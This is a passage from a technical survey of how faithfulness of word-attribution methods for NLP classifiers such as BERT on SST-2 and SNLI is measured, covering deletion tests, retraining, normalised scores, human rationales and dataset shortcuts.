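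This training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When the researchers removed tokens from SNLI inputs, BERT models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the removal method made little difference.

The ranking of explanation methods changed too. The scores below are for BERT on SNLI, in percentage points. The Anchors method looks for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction when the other words vary.

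| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |

Lower sufficiency is better, so Anchors beats LIME by eight points on the ordinary models but loses to it by four on the others. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. The order on comprehensiveness stays the same, but LIME's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 48 points to 32.

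The reversal may mean that the test on ordinary models was misleading, or that the new training produced models that LIME explains better. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities, because the explanations in the two columns are for different models. A team that wants to explain a published SST-2 classifier has the same difficulty, since retraining would replace that classifier with a different model. Counterfactual Training tests the right model only if people use the version trained this way.

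In 2026 the company Guide Labs turned this repair into a requirement. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how the output changes when someone alters the input or the model's internal values, within a stated tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training included such alterations, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

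The paper describes the company's own language model, Steerling-8B, which learns by reconstructing text with anywhere from none to all of its tokens masked, so masked inputs are not unusual for it. Madsen and colleagues credit a 2024 paper with using masked examples in fine-tuning, which is closer to how researchers train classifiers for the GLUE tasks. As with Counterfactual Training, the test then applies to the model itself, provided its training included masked examples from the start.

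By this standard, a masking test on an ordinary SST-2 classifier is hard to defend whatever the result. BERT's pretraining included mask tokens, but its sentiment head was not trained on masked reviews. The definition rules out such tests and provides no way to make them valid for existing models.

Attribution scores can disagree with a deletion test even when the validity condition is met. Steerling-8B's input attribution is leave-one-out with a mask marker, so it correctly predicts the effect of masking any single token. It can still be wrong about masking two tokens together. For "not good", the leave-one-out scores add up to three times the effect of removing both words. The model's familiarity with masks would not fix this, because the error comes from the interaction between the words.

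A deletion test hides the tokens that an attribution ranks as most informative. Random masking during training produces such inputs only occasionally, so a model may be less prepared for them than for the average masked sentence.

### Blanking out part of each word

The soft metrics in the EvalxNLP package avoid retraining. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, proposed them to disturb the input less and to make use of the size of the scores. Instead of removing a token, their method sets some of the numbers in its embedding to zero:

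$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } q_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The token's attribution score $a_i$ is on a scale from 0 to 1, with $q_i = a_i$ for soft sufficiency and $q_i = 1 - a_i$ for soft comprehensiveness. A token with a score of 0.75 and an embedding of 768 numbers keeps about 576 of them in the first test and about 192 in the second.

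This does test the original model, but a token that has lost three quarters of its numbers is still unlike any ordinary token. Zhao and Aletras describe the procedure as a special case of dropout, a training technique that randomly blanks out numbers inside a network. Models may therefore tolerate it better than missing words.

They judged the metrics by what Chan and colleagues call diagnosticity, the share of comparisons in which a metric prefers a real attribution to random scores. These are the averages over SST-2 and three other datasets:

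| Metric | Attention | Attention times its gradient | Input X Gradient | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.462 |

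The soft versions do better for every method. But random guessing would score 0.5, so soft comprehensiveness is only slightly better than chance and soft sufficiency is worse.

The figures for the ordinary metrics are surprisingly low, given that comprehensiveness scored the real attribution above a random one 75% of the time when Chan and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2. One possible reason is that Zhao and Aletras count any rise in probability as zero change. If removing the top words raises the probability for both the real and the random attribution, the two tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The studies also differ in their datasets and attribution methods, so it is unclear how much of the gap these ties explain.

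DeepLIFT scores highest on soft comprehensiveness but second lowest on ordinary comprehensiveness. In the EvalxNLP trial, it did especially well on the soft metrics, so that result may depend partly on the choice of metric.

### Tests that resemble the method

An attribution method can also have an advantage because it makes nearly the same calculation as the test. Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have to define "important" before they can compare methods. Their 2020 study starts from three definitions, each of which leads to a metric and to methods that suit it:

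- **Nudging:** important words are those whose embeddings, when shifted slightly, change the output most. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad follow from this definition.
- **Erasing:** important words are those whose embeddings, when set to zero, change the output most. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients follow from this one.
- **Blocking:** important words are those whose attention links, when cut, change the output most. Ranking words by their attention weights follows from this one.

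The link between erasing and gradient times input takes one line. If the output changed at a constant rate while the embedding $e_i$ of a word shrank to zero, the total change would be

$$f(x) - f(x \setminus i) \approx \sum_k e_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

and the right side is the gradient-times-input score. Gradient times input is therefore a forecast of the erasure test. Integrated Gradients improves the forecast by recalculating the rate at several points along the way.

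Two metrics can rank the same model's words differently. In an invented example, the output is $0.2a + 2b$, where $a = 10$ represents one word and $b = 0.5$ represents another. Erasing the first word lowers the output by 2, and erasing the second lowers it by 1. Gradient times input therefore scores better on the erasure test, because it ranks the first word higher. Lowering each value by 0.1 instead reduces the output by 0.02 for the first word and 0.2 for the second. The plain gradient scores better on this nudging test, because it ranks the second word higher.

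Liu and colleagues ran all three tests on 300 SST-2 sentences. Each method generally did best on the metric derived from its own definition. Integrated Gradients beat gradient times input on the erasure metric, as expected, because it better predicts the effect of erasure, but it did not consistently win on the nudging metric. When a metric matched neither method's definition, the ranking of the two methods was close to arbitrary.

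Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test an explanation by removing words, so they favor methods that also remove words, such as leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP. For someone who wants to know what happens when words are removed, a method that predicts this well is the right one to use. But it is an error to report the top-scoring method as the most faithful in general. A method can also gain an advantage by using the same output scale as the test, as in Delaunay's comparison of the two versions of Kernel SHAP.

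### When metrics disagree

Leave-one-out and LIME swapped first and last place on the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" when Chan and colleagues switched the metric from sufficiency to the fraction of tokens removed before the label flipped. Such a reversal can occur even when both metrics accurately measure what they are meant to measure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 for the full sentence, 0.97 for "amazingly" alone and 0.85 for "well" alone. Suppose also that the label flips only when both words are gone. One attribution ranks "amazingly" first, "medium" second and "well" third. Another ranks "well" first and "amazingly" second. The first scores better on sufficiency if only the top-ranked word is kept, but deleting words in the second order flips the label after two deletions instead of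 three.

The sentence has nine words, so the usual cut-offs of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% round up to one, one, one, two and five words, and three of the five test only the top word. If both words together are enough for 0.99 and "medium" has no effect, the average sufficiency is 0.016 for the first attribution and 0.084 for the second, so the first is better on sufficiency. But flipping the label takes three removals under the first attribution and only two under the second, so the second is better on the fraction removed, and the ranking depends on which metric a researcher reports.

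Lyu and colleagues find that researchers who measure faithfulness typically commit to one method of evaluation, and that results from different studies are often incompatible as a result. Chan and colleagues proposed diagnosticity as a way to choose between metrics. In formal terms, it is the probability that a metric $F$ prefers attribution $u$ to attribution $v$ when $u$ really is more faithful:

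$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Nobody knows which of two real attributions is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues' comparisons with random scores rest on the assumption that the real one is better. Besides SST-2, they used IMDB film reviews and AG News articles, and besides BERT, a small convolutional network. These are the averages over the three datasets:

| Metric | BERT | Convolutional network |
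|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Fraction of tokens before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Flip after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the low computation these metrics require is a stronger reason to use them than their accuracy. On SST-2, monotonicity was the most accurate metric for both models, although with BERT it beat comprehensiveness by only half a percentage point, which is about the size of the sampling error alone for 8,000 comparisons.

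The assumption that real attributions beat random ones also limits what the test can establish. Chan and colleagues prove that if the assumption is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$, but they cannot measure $\varepsilon$. If a tenth of the real attributions were worse than random scores, the error could reach ten points, more than the gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity in either column.

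The choice of methods can also favour some metrics. The real attributions came from LIME, leave-one-out, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. LIME and leave-one-out work by removing words, so a metric that also removes words should easily rank them above random scores. Most researchers want a metric to tell two real methods apart, which is harder than telling a real method from noise. Chan and colleagues suggest a stricter test for future work, using a simple model such as linear regression, whose correct explanation is known.

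### Comparing scores across models

A deletion score depends on the model as well as the attribution. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with four tiny models, each with four inputs and an output of 1 when all four are present. They remove the inputs one at a time and average the fall in the output over the four steps. They start with the highest-ranked input to measure comprehensiveness and the lowest-ranked to measure sufficiency.

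Trying every possible order gives the lowest and highest averages that any attribution could achieve:

| What the model computes | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| A sum with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| A sum with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7 if input 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if input 3 or 4 is | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 if inputs 1 and 2 are both present, plus 0.3 if 3 and 4 both are | 0.65 | 0.925 |

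The weights are a perfect explanation for each of the first two models, yet they score 0.75 on comprehensiveness for the first and 0.90 for the second, only because the second model concentrates its weight on one input. The last two rows show a more extreme case, in which the worst possible ranking for the fourth model scores 0.65, higher than the best possible ranking for the third.

Their remedy is to rescale each score by its limits for the model and input:

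$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Both perfect explanations then get a comprehensiveness of 1. (For sufficiency, where a low score is better, they get 0.)

Finding the exact limits takes far too long for most sentences, since 12 words have about 479 million possible orders. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds the order one word at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders. Keeping five partial orders was enough for most of their datasets, but AG News needed 1,000. By their formula, a 19-word sentence from SST-2 takes about 1,800 model runs when five are kept, compared with 19 for the ordinary score.

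The highest possible score also varies widely between real language models. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared unnormalised scores across models, and they question the studies' conclusions. The same doubt applies to the higher comprehensiveness scores of the retrained bank-message classifiers.

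On SST-2, Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalisation with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Of models | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Of attribution methods | 0.90 | 0.92 |

If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.43 means that about 29% of the pairs of models changed places, and 0.92 means that only 4% of the pairs of methods did. Normalisation does not always affect the ranking of models more, though. For comprehensiveness on SST-2, the rankings of models and methods changed by similarly small amounts, and for sufficiency on SNLI, only the ranking of methods changed (a correlation of 0.86).

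Normalisation cannot change how methods rank on a single input and model, because it rescales all their scores in the same way. It can change the ranking only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range of possible scores. Edin and colleagues conclude that normalisation is usually unnecessary for comparing methods on one model and dataset, but they have not tested enough models and tasks to rule out exceptions.

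Normalisation does not remove the out-of-distribution problem. Edin and colleagues also calculated the limits using mask markers, or the end-of-text marker for GPT-2, which has no mask marker. If a model reacts strangely to many markers in a row, that reaction will affect its limits.

### Optimising the score

Because anyone can calculate a deletion metric, a method can search directly for explanations that score well on it. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, random search draws many random sets of words, calculates the metric for each, and keeps the best set. It has a budget of about 1,000 model runs per explanation, the same as the other methods. Another method, Parallel Local Search, runs ten searches at once. Each search repeatedly tries swapping kept words for hidden ones and accepts a swap if the score improves.

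On SNLI with ordinary BERT models, LIME's sufficiency was 20.0. Random search reached −1.5 and Parallel Local Search −1.7, so the models were slightly more confident with only the chosen words than with the whole text. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and both kinds of training. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, beating random search in several of the ten comparisons.

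One interpretation is that LIME misses sets of words that really support the prediction. Another is that a search will find whatever inputs make the model confident, whether or not those words mattered in the full sentence. Results from Hase and colleagues' retrained models partly support the second interpretation. After Counterfactual Training, random search's sufficiency on SNLI got worse, from −1.5 to 15.4, and its comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, fell from 55.8 to 31.6. Hase and colleagues argue that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose presence or absence sends the model's confidence to an extreme. Outside SNLI, however, random search's sufficiency changed little, so the effect depends on the data.

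They recommend Parallel Local Search for models with Counterfactual Training and consider it reasonable to optimise the metrics for these models. But the metrics are then not independent evidence that the search explains the models well. The search also chooses a separate set of words for each cut-off, so it doesn't produce a ranking, and the best 5% of the words need not be among the best 10%.

A method can score well on a deletion test without explaining the prediction. Suppose an SST-2 classifier gives a lone comma a probability of 0.99 for "negative" and a lone "the" 0.99 for "positive". A procedure could look up the predicted label and highlight a comma for "negative" or "the" for "positive". Its sufficiency with one word kept would be almost perfect in every sentence that contains the word it needs. From the highlights, the user could infer only the predicted label, which they already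 know, and not which words led to it.

Comprehensiveness would probably expose this trick, since removing a comma from a full review rarely changes the output, and this is a good reason to report both metrics. The soft versions are easier to game, because an attribution that gives every word a score of 1 can do perfectly on both. Soft sufficiency then keeps the whole input, so the prediction stays the same, and soft comprehensiveness blanks out the whole input, which is the most any attribution can remove. To prevent this, a researcher has to rescale the scores so that every attribution blanks out the same total amount.

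## Comparing attributions with human judgement

Comparing an attribution with a human rationale does not require deleting words, so the model never processes the garbled sentences that are a problem in deletion tests. The comparison measures plausibility. It would also measure faithfulness if models relied on the same words as people, but experiments on entailment show that a model can reach the right label without relying on those words.

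### How people mark the words

*e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018) added rationales to the roughly 570,000 sentence pairs in SNLI. Each crowdworker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, and highlighted the words they considered essential for the label. They then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words. For the contradiction between "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the worker wrote that holding a stick means using one's hands. Training pairs have highlights from one worker, while validation and test pairs have highlights from three.

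The rules depended on the label:

- For entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise.
- For contradiction, they had to highlight at least one word in each sentence.
- For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis.

Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers to focus on less obvious evidence instead of words that the hypothesis repeats from the premise. These rules help people write good explanations, but a model doesn't follow them. If a classifier predicts "neutral" because of a word in the premise, a faithful attribution will disagree with the highlights. The highlights also justify the dataset's label, even when the classifier predicts a different one.

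*Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) argues that the e-SNLI highlights are a by-product of the written explanations and cannot count as explanations. For example, a reader can't learn from the highlighted words "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed" that holding something requires a hand. Attributions have the same limitation, so agreement between attributions and highlights can show only that they pick out the same words.

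For the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues put e-SNLI and six other datasets with human rationales into a common format, but none of the four GLUE tasks is among them. The closest match to SST-2 is a set of complete film reviews, each about 40 times as long as an SST-2 sentence. Researchers have derived rationales for the SST-2 sentences from the treebank's phrase labels, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) uses a version in which the rationales cover 46% of the words. But the people who rated those phrases did not mark them as reasons for a sentence's label.

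### Scoring the overlap

In the review "The acting is dull and the plot is tedious", a person might mark "dull" and "tedious", while an attribution's four highest-ranked words might be "dull", "plot", the second "is" and "tedious". Two of the four are marked, so precision is 0.5. Both marked words are among the four, so recall is 1. The F1 score is 0.67.

ERASER also scores whole spans. It divides the number of words that two spans share by the number that appear in at least one of them, and counts a match if the result is above 0.5. "Dull" matches exactly, but "plot is tedious" shares one of its three words with the person's "tedious", so its score of one third is too low to match. One of the two selected spans matches one of the two marked spans, which gives an F1 of 0.5.

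Both measures need a cut-off for the attribution's top words. To avoid choosing one, DeYoung and colleagues vary the cut-off and plot precision against recall. The area under this curve (AUPRC) is 1 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one.

People do not agree perfectly on which words to highlight. In e-SNLI, an individual's highlights have an average F1 of 0.80 against the majority of the three workers, and this overstates agreement because each worker's own highlights count towards the majority. An attribution with an F1 of 0.75 would therefore be close to human agreement.

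A low score can also understate a method's quality if people marked only enough evidence to justify the label. If someone marked only "dull" in a review that also said "tedious", an attribution that highlighted "tedious" would lose points despite finding valid evidence. DeYoung and colleagues collected more complete rationales for some test examples to reduce this problem.

The comparison also needs a baseline that does not use the model. According to *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025), workers highlighted about 18% of the words in e-SNLI, many of them verbs, nouns and adjectives. A program that always highlighted verbs, nouns and adjectives would probably match human highlights better than random selection does, regardless of which classifier was being explained.

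### Six methods on SST-2, STS-B and QNLI

Xie and colleagues used human judgement to compare the six methods that disagreed about "arc". They took a RoBERTa model for each of SST-2, STS-B and QNLI and drew 50 examples per task, 25 from each of two classes. Three crowdworkers judged every explanation. Their Interpretation Quality Score (IQS) adds three terms:

$$\text{IQS} = \alpha_1\,\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{|H_i \cap M_i|}{|H_i \cup M_i|} \;+\; \alpha_2\,\frac{1}{\ln(N-9)+1} \;+\; \alpha_3\,\frac{1}{L(y_H, y_M)+1}$$

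- **Plausibility:** $H_i$ contains the words a worker considers evidence for class $i$, and $M_i$ contains the words the method marks for it. The term is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged over the set of classes $C$. For STS-B, words that raise the score and words that lower it take the place of the classes.
- **Simplicity:** $N$ is the number of words the method marks. Up to ten words earn the full score of 1, the eleventh lowers it to 0.59, and 19 words give 0.30.
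- **Reproducibility:** $y_H$ is the worker's answer after seeing the explanation, $y_M$ is the model's output, and $L$ measures the error between them. It is the log loss for SST-2 and QNLI and the mean absolute error for STS-B.

The weights $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ add up to 1. With a third for each, the scores are:

| Method | SST-2 | STS-B | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input X Gradient | 0.753 | 0.712 | 0.617 |
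| DeepLIFT | 0.752 | 0.711 | 0.615 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.750 | 0.664 | 0.620 |
| LIME | 0.640 | 0.645 | 0.592 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.627 | 0.541 | 0.595 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.621 | 0.650 | 0.617 |

Input X Gradient comes first on two tasks and second on the other, but it never leads DeepLIFT by more than 0.002. Xie and colleagues also averaged the scores over 66 combinations of weights and got the same totals. This adds no evidence, because the combinations treat the three terms symmetrically, so each term's average weight is one third.

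The totals hide a disagreement between two of the terms, shown here on their original scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | SST-2 plausibility | SST-2 reproducibility | STS-B plausibility | STS-B reproducibility | QNLI plausibility | QNLI reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input X Gradient | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
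| LIME | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

On every task, the method with the highest plausibility has the lowest reproducibility or ties for the lowest. The differences in reproducibility are small and each task has only 50 examples, so the pattern may be due to chance. Still, the explanations that workers found most convincing were not the most helpful to them for predicting the model's output.

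None of the three terms measures faithfulness. If the classifier reached the same outputs for different reasons, the same explanations would get the same IQS. A program that looked up sentiment words in a dictionary and coloured "amateurish" and "atrocious" red could score close to 1 on SST-2 without any access to the classifier. The low scores for Integrated Gradients could therefore mean either that it misrepresents the model or that the model relies on words that people don't expect.

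Even as a measure of plausibility, the score is biased towards whatever explanation the workers saw. They looked at the coloured words before answering questions such as whether any red word should not be red, or whether any negative word was missing. Answering "no" each time was the quickest way to finish, and it gave the method a perfect score. If workers had marked the words before seeing any explanation, their marks would have provided an independent standard that could be used for all six methods.

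The reproducibility term lacks a control group of workers who guess the model's output without seeing an explanation. Xie and colleagues report 2,700 responses, which is exactly the product of three tasks, 50 examples, six methods and three workers, so no responses are left for such a group. Most people can tell whether a short review is positive without help, so a correct guess may not show that the explanation was useful.

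The STS-B result also provides little evidence about graded scores. Its reproducibility values correspond to an average error of roughly 0.05 to 0.09. People could hardly predict a model's score that closely on a scale from 0 to 5, so the workers probably used a narrower scale or chose between "similar" and "not similar".

### Shortcuts in the data

Agreement with people could stand in for faithfulness only if a model that gets the answer right had to use the evidence that people use. Researchers have tested this for entailment by hiding the premise, without which the task should be impossible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network.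 These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset | Always choosing the most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

(For MultiNLI, Poliak and colleagues used the validation pairs.)

The clues come from how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction, because negating the premise is an easy way to contradict it. Neutral hypotheses often add a purpose or a cause, and entailed ones replace specific words with general ones such as "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", they included "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment and "Some puppies are running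 to catch a stick" as an example of a neutral hypothesis.

These results show that shortcuts exist in the data, but not that a classifier given both sentences uses them. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this by dividing the test pairs into those their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. On matched MultiNLI, the best of three models given both sentences scored 87.6% on the pairs the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 64.1% on those it got wrong. This gap is consistent with the model using the same shortcuts, but the pairs with lower scores may simply be harder.

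McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a more direct test called HANS. They suspected that models trained on MultiNLI predict "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Models could learn this rule from the training data, where 2,158 such pairs are labelled "entailment" and only 261 have another label. The rule gives the right answer for the premise "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong one for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

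HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In half of the pairs, the overlap rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues tested four models, including BERT, and all four were almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Unfamiliar sentences alone would not explain such one-sided errors, so the models had probably learned something close to the overlap rule. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced the problem.

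These experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and most of the models in them are even older, but later studies have found the same kind of clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well when large language models write the hypotheses, so replacing crowdworkers with them does not remove the problem. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model that saw only SNLI hypotheses again learned to associate "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction.

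Word overlap is a useful clue in STS-B too. Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation*, divided the pairs at a human score of 3. Pairs at or above it share more than six words on average, and those below it share fewer than four. The number of shared words correlates with the resulting two-way label at 0.42, which is far too weak to solve the task. Sentences with similar meanings naturally share words, but overlap becomes a shortcut when a model ignores how the words are arranged, as the 2017 systems seem to have done with the man, the dog and the canoe.

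In QNLI, even a simple system that ignored word order did better than guessing. In SST-2, evidence is harder to distinguish from a shortcut. Relying on the word "dull" is usually reasonable, but a classifier that ignores a "not" before it will be right most of the time for an incomplete reason.

### How a faithful explanation can lose points

In the earlier example of the adult with the stick, a worker might highlight "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed". Two classifiers could both predict "contradiction", one by comparing the two sentences and the other without using the premise, because it has learned that "empty-handed" tends to appear in contradictions.

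A faithful attribution for the second classifier gives every word in the premise a score of zero. If it highlights only "empty-handed", its precision is 1 and its recall is one third, so its F1 is 0.5. An attribution that highlighted all three of the words people marked would have an F1 of 1, even though it wrongly indicates that the classifier used the premise. Choosing the method that agrees more with human highlights would therefore hide the shortcut.

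When a model relies on word overlap, a faithful attribution can conflict with human judgement. For "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", it would credit the repeated words "judge", "called" and "lawyer". A reader would object that word order matters, and the e-SNLI instructions steer annotators away from repeated words. The attribution should look wrong to them because it reflects the model's faulty reasoning.

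Some shortcuts still produce explanations that look right, as with "never" in the tourist office example. The e-SNLI rules make this likely for neutral pairs, where workers could highlight only the hypothesis. A faithful attribution for a classifier that uses only the hypothesis could then match the human rationale exactly.

### When people disagree about the label

Human rationales are based on the assumption that people agree on the label, but in MultiNLI people often disagree. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie and colleagues (2020) collected 100 labels for each of the SNLI and matched MultiNLI pairs in their dataset, ChaosNLI. They selected pairs for which only three of the five original labels agreed, so the dataset is useful for studying disagreement but not for estimating how common it is.

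Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of the task. McCoy and colleagues discuss the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". The actor may have helped the judge as well, so the pair is strictly neutral. But people normally take the premise to imply that the actor didn't, which makes "contradiction" reasonable too. McCoy and colleagues avoided the problem by using only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment".

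If 55 of 100 people label a pair neutral and 45 label it a contradiction, a rationale for the majority label leaves out the reasons of the other 45. Under the e-SNLI rules, that rationale also excludes every word in the premise, whereas a rationale for "contradiction" must include at least one. An attribution's score can therefore depend on a narrow vote about the label.

The e-SNLI workers saw the label before they highlighted anything, so their agreement figures measure how far people agree on the evidence for a given answer and don't reflect uncertainty about the label itself. ChaosNLI is still used to train newer models to handle ambiguous labels, for example in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), but its 100 labels per pair don't show which words the annotators found decisive.

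### What people can test

Explanations are for people, so a method that no one can use partly fails even if its scores are faithful. Human rationales can show whether an attribution points to evidence that a reader would recognise. They can also help find faults in a model. If deletion tests support an attribution that people find absurd, the model should be inspected more closely.

Researchers can measure usefulness more directly with a simulation test, in which people see an explanation and predict what the model will do. The reproducibility term in IQS is a simple version of this test. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the idea to attributions expressed in words and to rationales that a model writes itself.

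A simulation test, in which people predict a model's output, needs a control group that sees no explanations, and it should include enough examples that the model gets wrong. Someone who ignored the explanations and labelled every SST-2 sentence correctly would match Liu and colleagues' BERT classifier on about 45 of 50 sentences. Only the other five or so can be used to test whether explanations help people anticipate the model's errors.

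If an explanation marks most words red, a person can also guess from the colours alone that the model predicted "negative", without learning why. In a harder test, people see the explanation for one input and predict the model's output for an altered version. For example, the invented QNLI classifier accepts any sentence with a year when the question begins with "When". If the explanation highlights "1911", a person might correctly predict that the classifier will reject the sentence once "with a ceremony" replaces "in 1911".

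Testing whether an explanation helps people predict the effect of a change to the input measures its usefulness, but the result also partly reflects its faithfulness, because an explanation that names the wrong words will often lead people to the wrong prediction. People can also predict wrongly because the explanation is hard to read, or correctly because they guessed the model's behaviour from the task. Comparing their predictions with those of the control group shows how much the explanation helped, but not whether it describes the model completely.

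### Do convincing explanations tend to be faithful?

DeYoung and colleagues tested models in which one network selects words and another predicts the label from those words alone, so the evidence behind each prediction is partly known. They trained one version on human rationales and another on the labels only. On e-SNLI, the two versions predicted labels almost equally well, with F1 scores of 0.917 and 0.903, but the words selected by the first matched people's choices much more closely, with a token F1 of 0.692 compared with 0.379.

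DeYoung and colleagues regard both selections as faithful by construction, since the second network receives only the selected words. The selections are faithful to the second network, but they don't explain why the first network chose those words. A model can also predict the labels well from words that people would mostly not choose.

For attributions, the relation between agreement and deletion scores depends on the dataset. These are results from ERASER for models built on BERT:

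| Ranking | Film reviews, AUPRC | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | e-SNLI, AUPRC | e-SNLI, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

On the film reviews, the method that agrees best with people has the lowest comprehensiveness of the three, as in the Baidu benchmark's similarity task. On e-SNLI, LIME is best on both agreement with people and comprehensiveness. Either dataset alone would suggest a general rule that the other contradicts. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that the choice of faithfulness measure can also change the ranking.

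Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, conclude that attributions can be both faithful and plausible. They compared six attribution methods on SST-2 and two other classification datasets, using BERT and RoBERTa. They asked GPT-4, rather than people, to rank the words of each text by their contribution to the label. On a sample of SST-2 sentences, its rankings correlated at 0.71 and 0.77 with those of one NLP researcher, which is weak evidence that GPT-4 can represent people in general.

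Shapley values and LIME generally had the best deletion scores, and on SST-2 they shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the sentences are short. Choosing four words at random would give an overlap of about 54% for BERT, where the explained sentences average 7.4 words, and about 45% for RoBERTa, where they average 8.9. Over the full rankings, all the methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4.

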